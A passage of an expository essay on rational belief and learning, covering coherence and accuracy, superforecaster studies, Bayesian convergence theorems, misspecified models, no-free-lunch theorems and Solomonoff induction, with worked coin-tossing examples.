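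Choosing credences that dominate the old ones can also conflict with the evidence. Suppose our incoherent forecaster has read an excellent forecast that puts the chance of rain at 60%. The sensible repair is to keep 0.6 for rain and lower the other credence to 0.4. But this pair does not dominate her original credences, since it scores worse if the day is dry. Every pair that does dominate them has a credence near 0.5 for rain, which goes against the forecast. If she trusts the forecast, she can still prefer 0.6 and 0.4, because they have the best expected score (0.48, compared with 0.50 for the even pair). But the dominance argument gives her no reason to trust the forecast. Easwaran and Fitelson raised doubts in 2012 about whether accuracy alone can explain why people should respect their evidence. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew have replied that it can, and Christopher Meacham has criticised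 their replies.

### Being nearly coherent

No human being is perfectly coherent. A person with opinions about next year's election, the price of oil, and how each would affect the other could not work out all the logical relations among them. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel therefore propose measuring how far someone's credences are from the nearest coherent set, and counting people as more rational the closer they are. They also prove that moving directly towards that set always improves accuracy. If the forecaster goes only halfway, from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55, her inaccuracy score falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whether or not it rains. Reducing incoherence in some other way does not always improve accuracy. Credences of 0.9 and 0.15 are closer to coherence than 0.6 and 0.6, but on a dry day they are much less accurate.

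Babic (2021) argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that this way of ranking people depends too much on luck. He begins with Alice, who is in Seattle in November and carefully arrives at a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow. If the day is dry, she is unlucky, as Ben was with his fuel gauge, but not irrational. We judge her rationality by coherence rather than accuracy partly because coherence is not supposed to depend on events outside her control.

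Degrees of coherence do depend on such events, according to Babic. He imagines two people, A and B, with incoherent credences about the bias of a coin, where B's are further from coherence. They toss the coin once and both update by Bayes' theorem. B is still the less coherent of the two if the coin lands heads, but A is if it lands tails. Neither has made a mistake in updating, so it is odd to say that which of them is more rational depends on the toss. Full coherence does not have this problem, because someone who starts out coherent and updates by Bayes' theorem stays coherent however the coin lands.

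The example depends on people's incoherence persisting through the update. Bayesians ordinarily rescale the new credences to add up to 1, but Babic deliberately omits this step because it would remove the incoherence he wants to track. He admits that it is unclear how an incoherent person ought to update. A defender of De Bona and Staffel could reply that the problem lies in the updating rule, not in their measure. But until someone supplies a better rule, we cannot safely treat a person's distance from coherence as a stable sign of how well she reasons.

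### Coherence and accuracy in people

The theorem leaves open whether more coherent people also tend to be more accurate, which is a question for psychology. The field takes its vocabulary from the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who distinguished two standards for judging people. Correspondence is the agreement between a judgement and the fact it is about, and coherence is the consistency of a person's judgements with one another. He thought that psychologists disagreed about human competence partly because they were applying different standards. Researchers in the tradition of Kahneman and Tversky tested coherence, for example by checking whether people rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone, and found that people did poorly. Those who followed Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, tested correspondence and rated human competence more highly.

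Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, complains that "coherence" and "correspondence" have since lost their meaning. Some writers now use "coherence" for agreement with any formal rule, including rules that have little to do with consistency. Others have stretched "correspondence" to cover speed, saving effort, and even reproductive success. Polonioli recommends that researchers drop both terms and ask instead whether someone is following the rules of rationality or achieving her goals.

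Polonioli is right that the loose usage causes confusion. In the taxi-cab problem, for example, an answer of 80% is incoherent only in combination with the other figures in the story, so a person who doubts those figures, or hasn't understood them, may be consistent. But his replacement is too broad for a question about true beliefs, and Hammond's original, narrow definitions are more useful here. As Polonioli himself notes, a false belief can help someone achieve a goal, and this would count as a success under his second standard.

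Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have made the strongest case against testing for coherence. They study simple rules such as Take-the-Best. To judge which of two cities is larger, for example, a person using this rule considers the most reliable clue first (say, whether each city has a team in the top football league), stops at the first clue that separates the cities, and ignores the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this breaks some axioms of standard decision theory, yet such rules can be as accurate as methods that use more information, and meeting a standard of coherence can sometimes get in the way of accuracy. In 2016 Gigerenzer, Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig recommended that psychologists abandon coherence as a standard. They argued in part that bored people doing an artificial task in a laboratory do not show how good their judgement is. The usual reply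 is that doctors and judges make the same mistakes in their own work. The encyclopedia objects instead that nobody could use Take-the-Best without a consistent ranking of the clues, so even a rule meant to make coherence unnecessary requires some of it.

To find out whether coherent people are more accurate than incoherent ones, researchers have to measure coherence and accuracy in the same people, not just test how well a rule compares cities. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) report in *How generalizable is good judgment* that most studies that did this found only a weak connection. In one of them, Adam and Reyna asked experts about the risks of sexually transmitted infections. Some of the experts' judgements were close to the facts, while others contained large errors of coherence.

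Mellers and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had found so little because their subjects were too similar in skill. So they studied "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of the thousands of people who had entered forecasting tournaments run for the American intelligence services. In two online surveys, six months apart, they compared superforecasters with ordinary entrants and with undergraduates. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 ordinary forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186.

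The second survey included five problems that require Bayes' theorem. In one, 10 people in a sample of 1,000 have HIV and all of them test positive, as do 40 of the others, so a new person who tests positive has a 10 in 50, or 20%, chance of having HIV. This problem was solved correctly by 78% of the superforecasters, 49% of the ordinary forecasters and 44% of the undergraduates. The superforecasters did significantly better on all five problems. Their advantage was less consistent in the first survey. In a task about intercepted messages, people had to choose which two pieces of information would help them identify the sender. The superforecasters chose a useful pair 41% of the time and the other groups 36% and 32%, differences that could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters were better than both groups at picking the more informative of two medical tests. They were also better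 than the undergraduates at turning down a test that could not change the treatment, but not clearly better than the ordinary forecasters.

So people chosen for their accuracy were also more coherent, or at least no less so. This is evidence of a connection, but it doesn't show that coherence made them accurate. Superforecasters score higher on intelligence tests than the average forecaster and are more motivated. They had also worked in teams that shared information, whereas the ordinary forecasters in this study had worked alone and had no training in probability. Any of these differences could have improved both their forecasts and their answers to the problems. Mellers and colleagues report that a combined score for good judgement correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second, but that score also included how precisely people interpreted words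 such as "likely", so it didn't measure coherence alone.

The superforecasters were also far from perfectly coherent. On three of the five problems, most of them gave a wrong answer, and their wrong answers were generally about as far off as those in the other groups. Someone can apparently be among the best forecasters in the world and still be unable to apply Bayes' theorem to a problem about dice and urns.

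More practical evidence comes from studies in which people took coherence tests before making forecasts. Combined forecasts that gave more weight to people who had done better on the tests were in some cases over 30% more accurate than a simple average. The studies show that coherence can help decide whose forecasts to weight more heavily before anyone knows the outcome, although they do not show that any particular coherent person is reliable. Consistency checks are attractive for artificial forecasters for the same reason.

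## When evidence corrects a rational learner and when it does not

A forecaster who is confident of rain on a dry day can be coherent, so coherence alone will not correct her, but more evidence might. Many Bayesians have hoped that enough evidence will outweigh any reasonable prior and bring everyone to the truth, so that a bad starting point does not matter in the long run. Statisticians call this the "washing out" of priors.

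Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a learner knows only that its heads rate is either 0.3 or 0.6. She begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of 0.3. By Bayes' theorem, each head doubles the odds of 0.6 against 0.3 (because 0.6/0.3 = 2), and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If she sees 60 heads in 100 tosses, these updates together multiply the odds of 0.6 by about 219 million. She ends up favouring the true rate by about 219,000 to 1, despite having started with strong odds against it.

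### The convergence theorems

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that this kind of recovery is very general. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, sets out the result in full. Let θ be the unknown quantity, such as the coin's heads rate, and let Π be the learner's prior over its possible values. Each value of θ gives the possible observations certain probabilities, P<sub>θ</sub>, and the observations X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>, ... are independent of one another. The values also have to be identifiable, which means that no two of them give all observations the same probabilities. Then there is a set of values, to which the prior gives probability 1, such that if the true value θ<sub>0</sub> belongs to the set,

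Π(B given X<sub>1</sub>, ..., X<sub>n</sub>) → 1 as n → ∞

for every neighbourhood B of θ<sub>0</sub>, with probability 1 under P<sub>θ0</sub>. A neighbourhood here could be all the heads rates within 0.01 of the true one. So the learner eventually becomes as confident as you like that the rate is as close as you like to its true value.

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) gives a simple case where identifiability fails. Tossing a coin forever will reveal its bias, but not whether it is a nickel or a dime.

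Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related theorem in 1982 for hypotheses that a formal language can express, including claims about an infinite sequence as a whole, which no finite number of observations could prove. Let E<sub>n</sub> be the record of the first n observations, and suppose that any two possible worlds differ in at least one observation. Then P(H given E<sub>n</sub>) tends to 1 in worlds where H is true and to 0 in worlds where it is false, except in a set of worlds to which the learner's prior gives probability 0.

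David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had shown in 1962 when two learners will come to agree. Call their probabilities P and Q, and suppose that Q gives probability 0 to everything to which P gives probability 0. Mathematicians then say that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. As both learners see the same observations, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event,

sup<sub>A</sub> |P(A given x<sub>1</sub>, ..., x<sub>n</sub>) − Q(A given x<sub>1</sub>, ..., x<sub>n</sub>)|,

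tends to 0 with probability 1 according to Q. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. If Q happens to be the true chances, the theorem means that P's predictions become accurate. But if Q is just somebody else's opinion, the two people could agree more and more closely on the same mistake. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that on its Bayesian interpretation the result concerns only a Bayesian's beliefs.

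### What the theorems require

The prior must not rule out the truth. Bayes' theorem updates a credence by multiplying it, so a credence of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. The true heads rate itself can have a credence of 0, though, as long as every interval around it has a positive credence. A learner who spreads her credence evenly over all rates from 0 to 1 meets this condition, even though she gives each exact rate a credence of 0. Belot reports David Freedman's 1963 result that this condition is exactly what convergence requires when an experiment has finitely many possible outcomes.

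When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, a learner whose prior keeps the truth open may still fail to converge on it. Suppose the observations are counts of clicks from a device, with no upper limit. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses about the chances of each count, one true and one false, there is a prior that keeps the true one open in this sense but leads the learner towards certainty in the false one. Some priors always lead the learner to the truth in this problem, but they are very unusual in one mathematical sense.

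Doob's theorem still holds in such cases, because it allows an exceptional set of values to which the prior gives probability 0, and this set can be enormous. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a learner who is certain from the start that θ is 0. Every other number belongs to her exceptional set, so the theorem is true of her but useless. Miller thinks this criticism misses the point, since the exceptional set can be very small with a well-chosen prior. But he concedes that no one can use the theorem to find out whether a particular value is in the set.

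The theorems also put no limit on how many tosses the learner needs. If she starts at 1,000 to 1 against the truth, she needs about 36 tosses, on average, to get back to even odds. Starting from a credence of 10<sup>−100</sup> in the truth, she would need about 1,200. For any finite number of tosses, a prior can be so extreme that they won't overcome it. Learning also takes longer when the hypotheses are similar. If the coin's rate is 0.51 and the only alternative is 0.50, overcoming odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 35,000 tosses.

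Finally, the learner's assurance that the truth lies outside the exceptional set comes from her own prior. Someone certain that a fair coin lands heads 30% of the time is also certain that she will converge to the truth. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) remarks that Doob's result may be all a Bayesian needs, but that a frequentist needs more, because she wants a method to work whichever hypothesis is true.

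### Belot's charge of immodesty

Belot thinks that the convergence theorems force Bayesians to be proud, or guilty of "orgulity", an old word for pride. He imagines a learner who sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. After each digit, she states her credence that the whole sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block forever. She succeeds if her credence eventually stays at or above one half for a periodic sequence, or below one half for any other.

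Judging whether a sequence of digits is periodic is hard, because any finite string could begin a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one. Suppose the learner is open-minded, meaning that no finite string would settle the matter for her. An adversary could then choose digits that push her credence that the sequence is periodic above one half, then below it, and so on forever, so that she never settles on an answer. A learner who isn't open-minded does settle at some point, but her answer will be wrong for some of the ways the sequence could continue.

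Belot's argument is roughly this:

1. Every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, and an open-minded prior fails on typical ones.
2. Every prior gives probability 0 to the set of sequences on which it fails.
3. So a Bayesian must be certain that she will succeed.
4. A reasonable person who understood the problem could think that she had some chance of failing.
5. So Bayesianism forbids a reasonable kind of modesty.

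The learner fails on "typical" sequences in the following technical sense. Suppose two players build a sequence by taking turns to add a block of digits. One wants the learner to flip-flop forever, and the other wants to prevent it. The player who wants the flip-flopping can win whatever the other does.

Belot objects only to Bayesians' certainty that they will succeed. He does not blame them for failing, since every other method also fails on this problem. He also thinks they cannot dismiss the sequences that defeat them as sceptical fantasies like the demon, because in this problem observation eventually rules out every false hypothesis about the sequence.

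Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, criticize the use of "typical" in the first premise. They argue that the topological standard behind it is self-defeating, because it would require extreme prior credences about matters such as the long-run frequencies of observed events. They prefer to call people modest if new facts can resolve their disagreements, and they use Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to identify when this happens. *Pride and Probability* finds that success is typical for several natural classes of problem, and that failure is typical only for some problems in more complex classes. These replies make failure seem less widespread, but the periodicity problem remains, and premise 4 requires only some chance of failure.

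Adam Elga instead rejects the second premise. The convergence proofs assume countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of incompatible possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians think rationality does not require this rule, and without it a learner may give her own failure a positive probability. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart offered another account of modest credences in 2019. Gong et al. object that both proposals permit "deceptive" credences, which converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. If so, a learner who admits that she might fail has to allow for a failure worse than flip-flopping.

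Simon Huttegger replied in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) that the worry mostly disappears if we interpret convergence as learning from a very large but finite number of observations. Whether a sequence is periodic depends on all of its infinitely many digits, and nobody will ever see them all. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), he conceded that standard probability theory cannot properly express the idea that finite evidence can never settle some hypotheses, and he proposed a nonstandard theory that can.

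Huttegger's first reply is largely right for a bounded reasoner, who will never complete an infinite sequence and so loses little by having the wrong attitude toward what happens in the limit. But Belot's argument still damages the hopeful claim, because a guarantee that comes from the learner's own prior cannot reassure anyone who doubts that prior. This worry is much more ordinary than the periodicity problem, since in practice the prior often leaves out the truth altogether.

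### When every hypothesis is false

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, defines a model as misspecified when none of its parameter values gives the probabilities that generated the data. He observes that collecting more data usually reduces the influence of a prior but generally does not fix misspecification.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens to such a learner. Under certain conditions, her credence ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. The set may contain more than one, and then her credence need not settle down among them. The hypotheses in the set are those closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If g gives the true probabilities of the possible observations and f gives a hypothesis's probabilities, this is

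D(g, f) = Σ g(x) log [g(x) / f(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. The divergence is the average amount per observation, on a logarithmic scale, by which the true probabilities predict better than the hypothesis does. It is 0 if the two agree exactly, and otherwise positive. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this kind of result to much larger sets of hypotheses.

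Suppose now that the coin is fair, but the learner still allows only heads rates of 0.3 and 0.6. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.087 for 0.3 and 0.020 for 0.6, so her credence will go to 0.6. It goes there quickly. If she starts with equal credences and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 0.6 are

(0.6/0.3)<sup>50</sup> × (0.4/0.7)<sup>50</sup> = (8/7)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 794.

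A learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that its probability of heads is 0.6 or that it is 0.3. Exactly half the tosses come up heads, yet by applying Bayes' theorem correctly she reaches a credence above 0.999 that the coin favours heads. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds are about 10<sup>29</sup> to 1 in favour of 0.6. The calculation only compares the two hypotheses, and 0.6 does fit the tosses better than 0.3. Her mistake was to assume that one of them had to be true.

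### Certainty about evolutionary trees

Biologists use Bayesian methods to infer the family trees of species from DNA. The first such calculation used just 739 DNA sites and gave a tree for five great ape species a posterior probability of 0.9999. Yang and Zhu (2018) report in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that probabilities near 100% have since become so common that researchers usually print only the lower ones. Some of this certainty must be misplaced, because the same data can strongly support conflicting trees under different assumptions about how DNA evolves.

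To explain it, Yang and Zhu study what happens when a learner compares hypotheses that are equally wrong. In their example, the coin is fair and the learner compares heads rates of 0.4 and 0.6. Although neither rate is closer to the truth, the posterior moves away from one half towards 0 or 1. With 1,000 tosses, it lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in only about 27% of datasets, and with a million tosses in fewer than 1%. About half of very large datasets make the learner nearly certain that the coin favours heads, and the rest that it favours tails. This happens because the odds depend on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which tends to grow as the tosses continue, even though it shrinks as a proportion of them.

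A rational learner eventually favors the better of two hypotheses, but this can take many tosses if it is only slightly better. For a fair coin, a heads probability of 0.42 is a better hypothesis than 0.6, yet after 1,000 tosses the learner is more than 99% confident of 0.6 in 14.8% of datasets. This error occurs in more than 1% of datasets for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. It does not occur when both hypotheses are wrong in the same direction, as with 0.40 and 0.42.

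Yang and Zhu also simulated DNA from a "star tree", in which three species split from a common ancestor at the same moment. They then compared the three trees in which two of the species are more closely related to each other than to the third. The simulation favoured none of these trees, yet some datasets strongly supported one of them. They suggest that this effect may be a major cause of the suspicious certainty in real studies. Their mathematics makes this plausible but does not identify which published trees are wrong.

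### More data, worse curves

Sometimes a learner does badly even though one of her hypotheses is good enough for her purposes. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; shorter journal version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen tested the standard Bayesian way of fitting a curve to points. For each point they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they chose a horizontal position at random between −1 and 1, and a height that was random noise around 0. On tails, they put the point exactly at (0, 0). The best curve is therefore a flat line at height 0.

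The learner could choose among polynomials from a flat line up to degree 50. Her only false assumption was that the noise is equally large everywhere, but half the points, all at (0, 0), had none. The flat line was among her hypotheses, had substantial prior credence, and was the closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Even so, with 100 points her fitted curve wiggled and predicted badly. In these experiments, more data moved her credence towards increasingly complicated curves. When the points at (0, 0) were left out, her assumption was true and the same method did very well.

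This example apparently does not meet the technical conditions that Berk's result and similar theorems require, so it does not contradict them. The learner goes wrong partly because a Bayesian predicts with a weighted average of her hypotheses, and an average of many bad curves can assign higher probability to the data than any single curve, including the best one. The bad curves therefore gain credence together, although each is far from the truth. In a variant with one large but finite model, the learner recovered, but she needed vastly more data than she would have with a correct model. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often this happens with real data.

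### Learning that makes decisions worse

People who act on their beliefs, unlike the coin tosser, often change the evidence they get next, and this can make a false assumption much more harmful. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) analyses this mathematically and describes a team member who overrates himself. The team does worse than he expects, so he concludes that his teammates are less able than he thought and takes more control. This makes the team do even worse, and he blames his teammates again.

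In one version of the model, average output is a + φ − L(e − φ), where a is the agent's ability, φ is the unknown quality of his circumstances (such as his teammates), e is his action, and L is the loss from an action that does not match φ. The agent updates his belief about φ by Bayes' theorem, but he never doubts his overestimate of a. His beliefs stop changing when the average output he expects equals the average output he gets.

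For example, suppose that a and φ are both 0, so the best action and the best average output are 0 too. Let the loss be half the gap between e and φ. The agent thinks his ability is 1. If his action is fixed at 0, he explains why output is 0 instead of 1 by concluding that φ is about −0.67. That belief is false but does no harm. If he can adjust his action, he moves it to −0.67, output falls, and he lowers his estimate of φ to −1.11. Further adjustments lower it to −1.41 and then towards −2.

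| Agent's belief about his ability (truth: 0) | Can he change his action? | Loss per unit of gap | Final belief about φ (truth: 0) | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.5 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.8 | −5 | 4 |
| −1 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The agent does worse when mistakes do more harm, the opposite of what one would hope. Heidhues and colleagues prove this more generally, and show that an underconfident agent never loses more than the amount by which he underrates himself. At first his results are better than he expected, so he becomes too optimistic about φ, but the resulting bad decisions lower output and move his belief back towards the truth.

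The general results are theorems about an idealised agent, and they assume, roughly, that the best action depends in opposite ways on ability and circumstances, or hardly at all on ability. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a supporting laboratory test, in which letting biased people experiment and gather new information was sometimes counterproductive.

### Remedies

The obvious remedy is to consider more hypotheses. If the coin tosser also considers the true heads rate, 0.5, and starts with equal credences in all three rates, her credence in the true rate rises to about 0.89 after 50 heads in 100 tosses. The same approach helps in inferring evolutionary trees. When two distant branches happen to undergo the same DNA changes, a model that fits poorly may treat those changes as inherited from a common ancestor. According to *Phylogenomic mixture models outperform homogeneous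 and partitioned models*, richer models that combine several patterns of evolution do better.

But larger models are harder to compute and interpret, and Jewson warns that even very complex ones may be misspecified. Freedman's results also mean that a learner with a very large set of hypotheses cannot count on finding the truth just because it hasn't ruled it out. And no computable learner can consider enough hypotheses to cover every environment.

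A learner can also check whether her favourite hypothesis fits the data at all. Using Bayes' theorem, the coin tosser found that 0.6 was far better supported than 0.3. She could also have calculated that a coin with a heads rate of 0.6 gives 50 or fewer heads in 100 tosses less than 3% of the time, and 500 or fewer in 1,000 less than one time in a billion. This check works even if she has not thought of the hypothesis that the coin is fair, although it does not supply that hypothesis.

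A check can detect only the kinds of error it tests for. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* includes an analysis of horseflies in which tests on data simulated from the fitted model found good calibration for every parameter, but a comparison of tree shapes showed that the model's assumptions about trees were wrong. Heidhues and colleagues' overconfident agent makes a mistake that is even harder to detect. At his final belief, he predicts average output correctly and his errors have the distribution he expects, so even infinite data would not reveal that he is wrong about both himself and his teammates. Someone would have to vary his action deliberately or measure his ability in some other way to expose the mistake.

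The remedy that statisticians have studied most in recent years is to update more slowly. In Bayes' theorem, the learner raises the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis to a power w, called the learning rate:

new credence ∝ prior × (probability of the evidence)<sup>w</sup>.

With w = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and with w = 0 she learns nothing. In Grünwald and van Ommen's 100-point example, their method for choosing the rate from the data gave about 0.4, and the wiggly curve became nearly flat. Jewson describes a 2025 result by Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson that further justifies the rule in linear regression. A learner who makes assumptions only about the mean and variance of the data, instead of their full distribution, arrives at the same formula.

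Choosing w is difficult because the best value depends on the unknown truth. A single rate also cannot in general give the right amount of uncertainty about every parameter. Jewson reviews methods that replace the usual measure of fit with others less sensitive to outliers, and cites 2025 work by Marusic and colleagues that gives some of these methods a stronger justification. When no hypothesis is true, though, different hypotheses may be best under different measures, so the learner has to decide what she wants to use her beliefs for.

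Slower updating worked for the curves because the flat line was already among the hypotheses. The coin tosser's coin is fair, but her hypotheses do not include a fair coin. With w = 0.4, 50 heads in 100 tosses give her odds of about 14 to 1 in favour of 0.6, rather than 794 to 1. But after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds reach about 400 billion to 1.

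## Why no learning method succeeds in every environment

The coin tosser went wrong because none of her hypotheses was true. She would have done better with a method that could find any pattern without assuming what kind to look for. Philosophers have doubted since the eighteenth century that such a method could exist, and mathematicians and computer scientists have now proved that none does for several precise versions of the question.

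### Hume's problem and "grue"

In 1748 David Hume asked what justifies an inference from past experience to unobserved cases. Bread has nourished people until now, but it does not follow logically that the next loaf will. People draw the conclusion anyway, by what Hume called "a process of thought, and an inference, which wants to be explained" (quoted in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, 2026). Answering that such inferences have usually worked would be circular, because expecting them to keep working is another inference of the same kind.

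Incompatible hypotheses can fit the same evidence equally well, so the evidence can raise a Bayesian's credence in all of them. Nelson Goodman showed this in 1954 with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" disagree about the color of any emerald not examined before 2100, but both gave the evidence so far a probability of 1. Bayes' theorem therefore leaves the ratio of the Bayesian's credences in them unchanged.

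Whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. If we had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before 2100, otherwise green), we would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2100 and otherwise bleen. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald note in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), it would not help to be assured that past patterns will continue, because the past always contains several patterns that continue in different ways.

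Anyone who predicts that the emeralds of 2101 will be green is therefore relying on an assumption as well as on the emeralds already observed. In computer science, a learning method's inductive bias is the set of assumptions it uses to choose among generalisations that fit the same data. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since a method without any inductive bias could not predict anything.

### No free lunch

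Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from the earlier bowls alone, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three mornings there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences. A prediction rule specifies one guess for the first morning, two for the second (one for each possible outcome of the first bowl), and four for the third (one for each possible outcome of the first two bowls). That makes seven guesses, so there are 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 rules. The table shows how many correct guesses three of these rules make, all of which guess "tasty" on the first morning.

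| Actual sequence | Always "tasty" | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| TTN | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TNT | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| TNN | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTT | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTN | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| NNT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NNN | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each of the 128 rules gets three guesses right in one sequence, two in three sequences, one in three sequences, and none in the remaining one. If the eight sequences have equal weight, every rule averages 1.5 right out of 3, the same as guessing by coin toss. This is because, whatever the earlier bowls were like, half of the sequences that begin that way continue with a tasty bowl and half do not. A hundred tasty bowls beforehand would make no difference, since the next three could still turn out in the same eight ways.

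David Wolpert proved theorems of this kind in the 1990s for classification, in which a learner sees labelled examples and has to label new ones. Suppose a bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, and the learner has tasted six of the eight possible kinds. Each of the other two kinds could taste good or bad, which gives four possible combinations. Whatever she predicts, she is right about both kinds in one of the four cases, about only one kind in two cases, and about neither in one.

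Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, including cross-validation, a standard technique that tries out several methods on data held back from training and picks the one that does best. On his view, this is no more justified than picking the one that does worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes the same point about two scientists who choose in different ways from the same set of algorithms. Without assumptions about the world, there is no basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

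### What equal weights assume

The calculation is correct, but its conclusion depends on the equal weights. Giving every sequence of bowls the same probability amounts to being certain that each bowl is an independent toss of a fair coin. Someone certain of this will still give the next bowl a 50% chance of being tasty after a hundred tasty bowls in a row, so she has assumed from the start that there is nothing to learn. R. Bharat Rao and his colleagues made this objection in 1995, and George Boole had noticed in 1854 that such an assumption makes past experience irrelevant.

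Other weights give different results. Suppose we give equal weight to each possible number of tasty bowls (none, one, two or three) and divide each number's weight equally among the sequences with that many tasty bowls. TTT and NNN then get a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six sequences get 1/12 each. With these weights, "same as yesterday" averages 1.83 correct predictions, "always tasty" still averages 1.5, and "opposite of yesterday" averages 1.17.

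Wolpert knew this, and replied that for every set of weights that favours one algorithm over another, there is a set that does the opposite, so anyone who prefers an algorithm has to show that it suits the actual world. Many of his critics accepted this and answered that our world obviously has regularities. Wolpert agrees, but wants a justification that does not rely on experience, and Hume had already explained why that is hard to find. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics conceded too much. Counting sets of weights equally is as arbitrary as counting sequences equally, and Wolpert has not justified either.

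They propose a weaker claim that needs no weights. For any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In one textbook version, the learner sees at most half of the possible cases. For every algorithm, there is a situation in which it misclassifies more than a quarter of cases on average, while another algorithm makes no errors. This rules out a universal learning method, but it does not imply that all methods are equally good.

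Besides the data, many standard algorithms take as input a model that specifies which patterns to consider. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that such an algorithm can be justified relative to its model, because one can prove that it does about as well as the model allows. In this sense cross-validation is better than its opposite. The user still has to choose a model that suits the problem, which requires knowing something about the problem but doesn't require proving that nature as a whole is regular.

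Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real-world problems have a good deal in common. They measure a dataset's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost all strings of random digits are nearly as complex as possible. For example, at most one in 512 strings of 0s and 1s has a program at least ten digits shorter than itself. Real datasets are much more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image and tabular datasets, and could reject the hypothesis that the labels were random with extremely high confidence.

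The networks also favoured simple patterns outside the field they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into images and gave them to networks built to recognise pictures. The networks favoured the correct labels over random ones, even though these images had no spatial structure. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was also more likely to produce number sequences with short formulas, as were untrained language models.

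These experiments help explain why one kind of learner can do well on very different tasks. They do not solve Hume's problem, since the claim that future data will be as compressible as past data is itself a generalisation from experience. Goodman's problem also remains, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language with a short word for "grue" would make "all emeralds are grue" a simple hypothesis.

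### Solomonoff's universal predictor

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to consider every hypothesis that a computer could use to calculate probabilities. Suppose a learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to give a probability for each next digit. Let μ<sub>1</sub>, μ<sub>2</sub>, ... be all the computable hypotheses, and give each a positive weight w<sub>i</sub>, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. The learner's probability for a sequence x is then

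ξ(x) = Σ w<sub>i</sub> μ<sub>i</sub>(x),

and she predicts the next digit by the ordinary rule for conditional probability. Solomonoff's universal prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the computable hypotheses cover essentially any natural environment one could conceive of. Mark Schervish has remarked, however, that as far as he knows nature is not restricted to what statisticians can compute.

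Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes two guarantees for such a mixture. If one of the hypotheses gives the true chances, the learner's predictions converge to them with probability 1, by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. The second guarantee holds for every sequence, whatever produced it. The learner's loss on each digit is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability she gave it, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero and a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit. Since ξ(x) is a sum that includes w<sub>i</sub> μ<sub>i</sub>(x), it is at least as large as that term, so her total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log<sub>2</sub> w<sub>i</sub>. For a hypothesis with a weight of one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits, however long the sequence.

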